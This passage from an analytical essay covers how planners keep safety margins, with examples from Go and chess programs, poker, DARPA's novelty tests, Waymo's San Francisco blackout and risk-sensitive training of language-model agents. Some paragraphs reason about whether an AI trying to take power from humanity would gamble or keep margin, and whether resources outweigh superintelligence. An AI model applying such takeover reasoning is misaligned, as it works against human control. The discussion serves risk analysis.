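SAI instead makes the program underestimate its lead, so that points still seem to matter. On a small 9×9 board, this quickly reduced its chance of beating equally strong opponents. The loss was smaller when Morandin and colleagues used the adjustment only in positions where the program's estimated chance of winning was above 70%. The setting that gained the most points raised White's average winning margin from 8.9 to about 17 points, while White still won at least 60% of games, compared with 69% without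 the adjustment.

### Gambling when behind

The same objective favours risk when the program is losing. Suppose the final score follows a Gaussian distribution, and the program can choose between quiet play with a standard deviation of 5 points and complicated play with a standard deviation of 15. Its chances of winning are then:

| Expected result | Quiet play | Complicated play |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead by 5 | 84% | 63% |
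| Behind by 5 | 16% | 37% |

A losing program may improve its chance of winning by making a move that lowers its expected score. If a wild move lowers the expected score by another 3 points but raises the standard deviation to 20, the chance of winning is 34%, twice that of quiet play. Wu notes that strong players of many strategy games prefer simple options when winning and seek complications when losing.

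Likewise, the driver with a train to catch takes the long road if the train leaves in 30 minutes, but gambles on the short one if it leaves in 15. A planner with an all-or-nothing goal leaves a safety margin when it is ahead. The pessimists assume that capable planners do this in general, but an AI that set out to take power from humanity would start far behind, so an all-or-nothing goal would favour gambling.

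### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players have long evened out a difference in skill by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which they call giving odds. Ordinary chess programs are poorly suited to giving odds because they assume the opponent will find the best reply. When they start without a queen, they therefore evaluate nearly every move as losing.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, has several versions built for odds games. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) introduced "contempt", which adjusts the program's estimated chances of winning, drawing and losing for the difference in the players' ratings. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed the search, which begins normally by examining an opponent's promising replies more often than the others. After a set number of visits to a position,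 the search freezes those proportions, even if deeper search shows that one reply is much better.

Suppose a trap wins 50% of the time if the opponent overlooks the right reply, and 10% if the opponent finds it. A safe move wins 20% of the time. An ordinary search eventually concentrates its visits on the right reply, values the trap at 10% and plays the safe move. If the frozen proportions give the right reply only 40% of the visits, the search values the trap at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%, so the program sets the trap.

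Joshi tested both searches without a queen against a fixed opponent. The table gives the share of games won.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

More computation eventually made the ordinary program play worse, because it became better at refuting its own traps. Extra search kept helping a program with a more realistic model of its opponent.

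The odds versions of Leela Chess Zero have done well against strong players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. An earlier program, Komodo Dragon, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 games against grandmasters at the same handicap. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* gives the results of Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers slow games with prize money and fast games against top-50 grandmasters. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight.

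| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Starting time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 min | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 min | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | World top 50 | Mostly 3 min | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Jerusalem club players and masters | 90 min | 22–9 |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 min | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight prize. Several other grandmasters tried and failed.

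Leela gets these results by avoiding exchanges and keeping the position complicated. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows it retreating a knight to a worse square to prevent a trade, and choosing pawn structures that few people have studied. The grandmaster Sadler writes that it may sacrifice a couple of extra pawns to create winning chances. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with 90% or more. The five human wins came from trading pieces to reach endgames where the extra material was decisive.

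More thinking time also helps people use their advantage. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means winning odds of ten to one. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but 2321 in the slow Jerusalem games, though Leela played quickly in those games, with up to 12 in progress at once. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games an international master rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even at knight odds.

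Casual online games may make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or choose a harder setting once they win regularly, and that they copy Leela's fast pace. The prize money and long games in Jerusalem reduced these problems, but many of the players there were young and probably stronger than their ratings.

### Games with hidden information

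A strategy that exploits one opponent's mistakes can fail against another who expects it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper beats someone who always plays rock, but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Choosing each option at random a third of the time prevents an opponent from exploiting a pattern, but wins no more often against a predictable player.

Poker programs face the same choice when they decide how often to bluff. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and a player has a hand that is sure to win half the time and a hand that is sure to lose the other half. The player can bet 100 chips or show the cards. The opponent can't tell which hand the player has, and can call the bet or give up the pot.

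| Player's strategy | Opponent always gives up | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 50 chips | 100 chips |
| Bluff with half the losing hands | 75 chips | 75 chips |
| Always bluff | 100 chips | 50 chips |

Bluffing half the time guarantees an average of 75 chips whatever the opponent does. Against a predictable opponent, it can earn 25 chips fewer than the best strategy, and this loss is its price of robustness. As with the coin toss between two short roads, randomness protects the player from an opponent who would otherwise pick the most damaging response. Carnegie Mellon University's Libratus used approximately balanced strategies of this kind to beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017.

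In Stratego, players can't see the rank of an opponent's piece until it clashes with one of their own, so a strong piece loses much of its value once exposed. DeepMind's DeepNash, which reached expert level in 2022, varied its starting layouts, bluffed with weak pieces and sometimes gave up material to keep its best pieces secret. In 2025 another program, Ataraxos, far surpassed the best human players.

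StarCraft II players must also manage an economy and make decisions in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019, ranking above 99.8% of active players. It trained against a population of other programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in its strategies. An earlier version often built more workers than professionals thought necessary, which left it with spares when opponents raided its base.

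### Whether resources outweigh skill

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the writer Erik Hoel argues that small differences in starting position can make intelligence irrelevant. Even a mediocre chess player, he writes, would easily beat a superintelligence that had only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a 30-second delay at the start would probably let great human players win consistently. Hoel expects intelligence to matter less as games become more complex, because prediction gets harder and numbers and position matter more. He compares an AI trying to conquer the world to a StarCraft player who starts with one worker on a map full of enemy bases.

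Even a strong player will lose if the handicap is large enough. Morandin and colleagues measured how large a handicap SAI could overcome in 9×9 Go by taking points away from strong versions of the program. The weaker opponent was still better than a strong amateur.

| Points taken away | Wins against an equal | Wins against the weaker opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 97% |
| 2 | 23% | 94% |
| 4 | 15% | 84% |
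| 6 | 6% | 64% |
| 8 | 2% | 16% |

When the players were equally strong, giving up 2 points cut a player's share of wins by more than half. Against the weaker opponent, the strong versions could give up 6 points and still win most games, but their advantage collapsed at 8.

The chess results show that Leela can overcome a much larger handicap than most players would have guessed. They also count against Hoel's claim about complexity. Leela relies on complications to overcome a missing rook, and people beat it by simplifying the game. Complexity makes prediction harder for both sides, but it may hurt the weaker player more. Neither program tests Hoel's most extreme case or his 30-second delay, because Leela doesn't play with only a king and pawns, and AlphaStar's matches began with equal resources.

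The comparison with conquering the world also assumes that the AI starts with a single worker. One reader's comment on the essay objects that people might voluntarily hand over decisions to AI, which would make that assumption false. Another comment gives nearly the same reply as the pessimists, saying that a plan that works in any weather doesn't need a forecast.

### Known rules and unlimited practice

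All these programs play games with fixed rules, and they can practise as much as their computers allow. Wu's program played 4.2 million games against itself, and according to Joshi, AlphaZero played 44 million. By December 2025 the Leela odds versions had also played more than a million games against people, which gave their developers plenty of evidence about the mistakes people make.

A program that loses a game can play another. Leela lost 5 of its 31 rook-odds games in Jerusalem, an excellent result given that it started each one without a rook. A planner with a single attempt at something irreversible would face the same chance of losing, but it would have no other games to offset a loss and would not have practised against its actual opponents.

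## Surprises outside the model

Game-playing programs never face a rule change mid-game, and the other planning methods also assume that nothing happens outside their models. A robust policy is safe only against the models in its uncertainty set, and a chance constraint holds only if errors follow the distribution the planner assumed. The driver who takes the long road loses the guaranteed time of 20 minutes if the bridge collapses.

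Suppose a planner calculates a risk of failure $\delta$, and there is also an independent probability $\varepsilon$ that something outside the model ruins the plan. The true risk is then

$$\delta+\varepsilon-\delta\varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, lowering the calculated risk from 1% to 0.001% lowers the true risk only from 1.99% to 1.001%. For a vehicle with a Gaussian position error of 1 metre, that reduction requires almost 2 metres of extra clearance. The planner can't calculate $\varepsilon$ from its model, but a record of how often surprises occurred during earlier plans would give a rough estimate.

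### Kinds of novelty

*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) studies novelties, or changes outside the planner's model, that come suddenly and without warning and that the agent must handle by itself, with little time and experience. A company that collects data from its cars and updates their software a month later is solving an easier problem.

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, and chemicals from a volcanic vent damage its batteries. Langley sorts such changes into four kinds:

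- Changes to the setting, such as a stronger current or a larger area.
- Changes to the things in it, such as a new species or a new type of vehicle.
- Changes to processes, such as hailstorms or slower steering.
- Changes to constraints, which include physical laws, other agents' goals and social rules.

DARPA, the American military research agency, used a longer list of eight types of novelty in SAIL-ON, a research programme that ran from 2019 to 2023. Holder and colleagues illustrate the eight types with chess.

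| What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player a piece |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
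| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

A chess program would not need to adapt to a slower opponent, but a rule that returned captured pieces to play would disrupt its evaluation of every exchange. An opponent can also create a novelty without changing the rules. Holder and colleagues mention the "cyclic" attacks on strong Go programs, which exploit a kind of position that the programs evaluate incorrectly.

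### Testing agents without warning

Researchers who design both an agent and its test know what changes are coming, so the test isn't a real surprise. DARPA therefore kept the ten teams that built agents separate from the six that ran the evaluations. By the end, each agent had to handle all eight types of change in three domains and a military domain. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds at structures.

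Each trial begins with ordinary games. At a point unknown to the agent, something changes and stays changed. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, varying when the change occurs. They also run a baseline agent with no special ability to handle novelty under the same conditions.

The evaluators score detection by how often the agent reports a change after it happens, with no earlier false alarm, and by how many games it needs to notice the change. Ordinary accuracy scores can mislead here, as Pinto, Renz and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*. An agent that reports a change in every game gets 50% on one common measure without having detected anything.

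Two ratios measure adaptation. Suppose the baseline agent wins 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, while the adaptive agent wins 60% after it. The first ratio is the fraction of the original performance that the adaptive agent keeps, which is 60/80, or 75%. The second is the adaptive agent's share of the two agents' combined performance after the change, which is 60/(60 + 30), or 67%. A share of 50% would mean that adapting made no difference. The second ratio is useful because some changes make the task harder for every agent, so even a perfect agent would score below the old level.

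In the last phase, agents also had to characterise the change as one of the eight types. This did not significantly help them adapt. Recovery also didn't depend directly on detecting the change accurately. Holder and colleagues found that some agents kept performing well without adapting, because their methods didn't rely on whatever had changed. They also found no way to tell in advance how difficult a change would be. In a separate test with altered physics in Angry Birds, people still did better than the AI agents.

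A simple rule can be hard to beat when conditions vary. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which programs directed teams of firefighters while fires and firefighters appeared and disappeared. The two best entries used neural networks, but neither did significantly better than always fighting the smallest fire. Entrants knew that conditions would vary, so this was a milder test than SAIL-ON's.

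### An agent that repairs its model

Ordinary replanning makes a new plan from the same model, so if the model is wrong, it can repeat the same mistake. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, tested an agent called HYDRA that changes the model first. In a simulated campaign of 20 battles, its aircraft had to destroy a ground target without being hit by missiles. Suppose the enemy's missiles suddenly gain range. HYDRA then works as follows:

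1. **Predict.** It combines a handwritten model of the mission with a drone's report of enemy positions. It plans a route outside the range of the missiles and predicts that the target will be destroyed and both aircraft will return.
2. **Compare.** After the battle, it measures how far the result was from the prediction. Each lost aircraft adds 10 to this score, so losing both gives 20. A score above a set threshold suggests that something has changed, since ordinary noise would seldom produce so large a difference.
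3. **Repair.** It tries small changes to the model, such as a longer missile range, a tougher target or an area of bad weather. For each one, it recalculates what the model would have predicted. Adding one map square to the missiles' range explains the losses, so HYDRA adopts that change. If several repairs explain the result equally well, it takes the smallest.
4. **Plan again.** In the next battle, the aircraft take a route that avoids the larger danger zone.

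The table gives the share of battles in which the aircraft destroyed the target in the more realistic of two simulators. The baseline agent is HYDRA without the ability to detect changes and repair its model.

| Change | Baseline, before | HYDRA, before | Baseline, after | HYDRA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer missile range | 100% | 78% | 0% | 9% |
| Tougher target | 100% | 83% | 0% | 64% |
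| Bad weather | 100% | 100% | 0% | 71% |

HYDRA recovered much of its performance in two of the three cases. When the missiles gained range, it mostly gave up the target but saved 64% of its aircraft, while the baseline agent lost all of its aircraft. In a fourth test, a site that the aircraft must not hit appeared near the target, and the right response was to call off the attack. The baseline agent hit the site in every battle, and HYDRA hit it in 5% of battles.

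HYDRA's ability to adapt also hurt its performance before anything changed. In two of the tests, it destroyed the target 22 and 17 percentage points less often than the baseline, and these figures match its rates of false alarms. An agent that is quick to conclude that the world has changed will sometimes repair a model that was right. Chao and colleagues say that HYDRA's model did not yet capture all the ordinary randomness of this simulator.

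The repairs were fast, taking between 7 and 74 seconds in the simpler simulator. Failed missions were a bigger drawback than repair time. HYDRA repairs its model only after a battle is over, so it usually had to go through one bad battle before it could adapt, and a planner with a single attempt would gain nothing from this method. Bad weather took three rounds of repair because a storm anywhere along the route could have explained the first failure.

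HYDRA also succeeded with wrong explanations of what had changed. When advanced enemy aircraft appeared, it often inferred that the missiles had gained range. Its new route avoided the missiles and, by luck, the enemy aircraft too. This may partly explain why identifying the change correctly helped so little in SAIL-ON.

HYDRA can change only the parts of the model that people chose in advance, so it can discover that a number is wrong but can't add a kind of thing that the model lacks. If the driver's model had a variable for the long road's travel time, HYDRA could raise it after the bridge collapsed. If the model treated that time as fixed, HYDRA would have to attribute the mismatch to something else.

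### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared for dark traffic lights. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On the day of the fire, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights.

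According to Waymo's (2026) filing with California's regulator, the first lights failed at about noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level. The remote staff fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops.

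A simple model shows how such a backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose 800 cars are in the area, and the remote staff can answer at most 30 requests a minute. Each answer takes a minute, and a car stands still until it gets its answer.

| Driving time between requests | Requests per minute if no car had to wait | Cars standing still | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 min | 13 | 13 | 1 min |
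| 20 min | 40 | 200 | 7 min |
| 10 min | 80 | 500 | 17 min |

When each car requests help once an hour, the staff keep up easily. If the cars request it three times as often, a quarter of them are standing still at any moment. No single car does anything unusual, so testing one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem. The calculation for the whole fleet fails because it assumes that cars need help at different times. A power cut makes them need it at the same time, just as the storm blocks ten roads at once.

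The stopped cars then got in other people's way. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and a fire crew that found a car blocking its street. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. Some of the cars also blocked each other. A post from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, points out that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car independently, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

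Waymo called the event a "novel challenge". The SFMTA replied that big power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen, whatever companies call them, and that companies should plan for them. It also recalled an evening in June 2025 when dispatchers made five calls and spent 38 minutes on the hotline without getting an effective response. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The event was a surprise in that Waymo's plans did not cover it, but people who thought about the whole fleet could have predicted it.

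Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in cars' requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send requests less often. Neither measure would have prevented the next failure, in July 2026, when Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations that they have "no script to handle" as the company expands to new cities. In November, Waymo cars held up traffic on flooded streets.

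### Games without instructions

Language models have become much better at working out unfamiliar rules. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a few possible inputs, such as directions and clicks. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the inputs do or how to complete a level. Later levels add new objects and rules.

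The score compares the number of actions a program takes with the number people take when playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a program that needs twice as many actions as a person gets a quarter of the credit for that level. A program gets no credit for a level it doesn't finish.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all of the benchmark's games when they came out, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on an adapted one. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The perfect score required the adapted set-up, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026*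 (2026).

The two set-ups differ in what the model retains. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These changes give the model no hints about the games, so the higher score fairly measures what it can do with a better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same changes had already tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

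GPT-6 Astra described how each game worked in logical rules, using a shorthand it had invented. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. This goes well beyond HYDRA, which could only adjust variables that people had chosen. The result weakens the argument that AI planners fail whenever their designers have not described the situation in advance.

The games still differ from real-world surprises. The player knows from the start that the rules are unknown, whereas Waymo's cars had no warning that their usual way of getting help was about to fail. Every game has a solution that ordinary people can find. A bad move in a game also wastes only a few actions or forces a restart, whereas a driver can't test a damaged bridge by driving onto it and starting over if it collapses.

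### Hypotheses that leave things open

A planner may also have to act when none of its models is right. A Bayesian planner assigns a probability to each model on a list and raises the probability of those that predict well. The usual guarantees for this method require the true model to be on the list. But the world is far larger than any planner in it, so no planner could fit a complete and exact model of the world in its memory.

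Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020, for this situation. In their theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The planner gives each hypothesis $\Psi_i$ a weight $w_i$ and looks for the policy with the best weighted worst case:

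$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i w_i\,\min_{\mu\in\Psi_i}\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[U]$$

Here $\mu$ is one of the distributions in the set and $U$ is the total reward. With only one hypothesis, this is the same kind of calculation as robust planning, but this planner starts with many sets and learns which of them fit.

Suppose the short road is always open on even dates. On odd dates it is blocked half the time, in a pattern too complicated for the driver to model. A Bayesian driver whose models all assume the same chance of a blockage every day will come to estimate that chance at about 25%. The short road then seems to average 22.5 minutes, so this driver always takes the long road, which takes 20 minutes.

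An infra-Bayesian driver can use the hypothesis that the short road is open on even dates and that anything is possible on odd dates. This driver takes the short road on even dates and the long road on odd dates, and averages 15 minutes whether or not the short road is open on odd dates. The hypothesis is incomplete, but the part about even dates is true and useful.

Learning is harder with a set of distributions than with a single one. A planner that recalculates the worst case after every observation may abandon its original plan, like the driver who gets off the late ferry and changes roads. Kosoy and Appel's rule for updating avoids this by recording, for each distribution, the reward expected in the courses of events that did not happen.

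The theory weakens the assumption behind the guarantee without removing it. The planner's hypothesis can leave details out, but the details it includes must still be true. The collapse of the bridge makes "the long road takes 20 minutes" false, and a hypothesis that leaves out both roads gives no guarantee about the trip. Ordinary planning is the special case of infra-Bayesianism in which every set has one member, so infra-Bayesian planning can't be easier to compute in general.

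### General reserves and listed hazards

A planner can leave a safety margin against a particular hazard, as the driver does by taking the long road, or keep a general reserve, such as spare time.

General reserves are cheaper than separate ones when hazards are independent. Suppose a company faces ten independent mishaps, each of which has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $30,000. A separate fund for each would tie up $300,000. A single fund of $60,000 covers any two mishaps, which is enough in 99.9% of years, and it can also pay for a mishap that nobody listed. But if one storm causes all ten, the general fund covers only a fifth of the loss, which the separate funds would cover in full.

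Waymo's remote staff are a general reserve of this kind. They can help with almost anything that confuses a car, including situations no engineer thought of. A small staff is normally enough, because few cars need help at the same moment. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 70 people for about 3,000 cars. The power cut overwhelmed this reserve because so many cars needed help at once. Marking blacked-out areas guards against one listed hazard, but it also leaves the staff free to deal with others. The two kinds of margin therefore work best together, with specific measures for hazards that strike everywhere at once and a general reserve for the rest.

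The difficulty with the pessimists' reply is deciding how large a general reserve should be. The planner can't use a model to estimate the damage from events the model leaves out and has to rely on how badly earlier plans went wrong, but the next surprise may be larger than any before it. An opponent who learns the size of the reserve can also try to exhaust it.

Stopping is the most general reserve. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its whole San Francisco service before a series of storms, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines*. This protected its cars against almost anything the storms could do to the streets, though Waymo lost every fare until the service resumed. But during the power cut, each car also stopped while it waited for help, and the stopped cars blocked the ambulance. Stopping is safe only when everyone else can carry on around whatever has stopped, and a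 planner that is competing with others may lose by stopping.

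## Margin in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code, filling in a web form or sending an email, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. These agents are the most general planners in use today, but developers usually build them without uncertainty sets, risk measures or limits on the probability of failure. Any margin they keep must come from their training, their instructions or the software around them.

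### What the training rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The 2025 paper *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* describes the standard objective as maximizing average reward. Its method makes this objective risk-sensitive so that the model explores more.

If a task is scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average reward is the chance of passing. An agent trained on this reward has a reason to keep margin, as do Go programs that maximise their chance of winning. Testing its code before submitting it makes a pass more likely, and the extra time does not lower the reward.

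However, every failure scores 0. An agent that stops and reports it is stuck scores no better than one that deletes the user's files, and a guess scores at least as well as an honest refusal. Unless the grader also penalises damage, the agent learns to fail less often but doesn't learn to limit the damage when it does fail.

Rare failures also have little influence on training. *RiskPO* (2025) describes GRPO, a widely used training method that compares several responses to the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight responses succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A disaster that occurs once in a thousand attempts would appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

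Some developers reward speed as well. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the agent gets up to five turns, and the reward for a correct answer shrinks as it uses more of them. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and could raise this to 94% by using one more turn to check its answer. If that turn cuts the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.9, checking lowers the average reward from 0.90 to about 0.85, so the agent learns not to check.

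### Rewarding the best of several attempts

People often ask a model the same question several times and keep the answer that works. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) gives this as a reason to train for pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the idea to graded scores, where only the best of the $k$ responses counts.

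With graded scores, this objective favours risk. Suppose the short road is blocked with probability 0.3, so it averages 25 minutes against the long road's 20. If the driver makes two trips and only the faster one counts, the short road averages

$$10+50\times0.3^2=14.5$$

minutes, and the long road still takes 20. A driver trained on this objective takes the short road, because a jam hardly matters when there is another attempt. The name of one such method, *RSPO* (2025), stands for "risk-seeking policy optimization".

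With pass-or-fail rewards, the trouble arises between tasks. For any single problem, a higher chance of success on one attempt also means a higher chance on several. But a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to solve one can make it worse at another. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how training for pass@k can reduce success on single attempts in this way. Here is an example with two problems and four attempts at each:

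| | Easy problem, one attempt | Hard problem, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 10% | 50% | 67% |
| After | 60% | 30% | 45% | 87% |

The change is a large improvement for someone who can check four answers and discard three, but it makes matters worse for someone who needs the first attempt to work. Best-of-several training suits mathematics problems, where a wrong answer does no damage, much better than it suits agents that place orders or change a live database.

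### Training against the worst responses

Other researchers have trained language models to optimize their CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by training on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses that method to train separate models for different shares, and also trains a single model that lets the user set the share when asking for a response.

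They tested the models on three tasks: answering without causing harm, continuing a film review in a positive tone, and continuing a text without toxic language. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

| Task | Scored over | Trained for worst 10% | Trained for worst 90% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
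| Positive reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.105 |
| | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 | −0.083 |

On the film-review task, the cautious model more than doubled the score for the worst fifth of responses, but its score over the worst 80%, which is close to an ordinary average, was about a tenth lower. That loss is uncertain because scores on this task varied by about 0.25 between training runs. On the other two tasks, the cautious model did better on both measures.

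These results come from a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, though Liu and colleagues report similar results for models with up to 8 billion. More importantly, the model writes only one response, so the experiment doesn't test whether an agent that takes a hundred steps might also abandon its plan partway.

*RiskPO* applies risk measures such as CVaR to the tail of problems that the model hasn't yet mastered, in order to learn more from them. This should make the model better at hard problems, but the objective doesn't make it more careful with problems it can already solve.

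Training on the worst cases makes mistakes in the training data more damaging. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a program that learns from people's comparisons when an adversary has reversed some of them. Their bound on the total shortfall during learning has one part from ordinary learning and another from the reversed comparisons. Narrowing the objective from all cases to the worst 10% increases the first part about threefold and the second tenfold, because errors about those cases carry up to ten times their usual weight.

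### What certainty costs in task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It first times skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and defines the 80% horizon in the same way. Both horizons refer to human working time, and agents usually finish much faster.

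*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's report that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of mid-2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A user who wanted success four times in five instead of half the time had to choose tasks about five and a half times shorter. The added robustness limited what the user could attempt, instead of using more time or fuel. If the same curve held at higher success rates, 99% success would have required tasks of about half a minute.

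METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99%. The same author warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. Better results on very long tasks can tilt the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the agent is no less reliable on short ones.

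Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds another problem with treating the gap as the task length given up for greater reliability. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AIs, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within that range, so a small change in ability can change the horizon a lot.

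Horizons have grown quickly since GPT-5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's latest results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

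METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. So reliability in this sense has grown along with ability, but the proportional gap between the two horizons hasn't closed. If the week refers to 50% success and the ratio is still what it was for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is now about 7 hours. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, however, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues cite earlier work by several of their group and say that agents have improved much more slowly on measures of reliability than on average accuracy.

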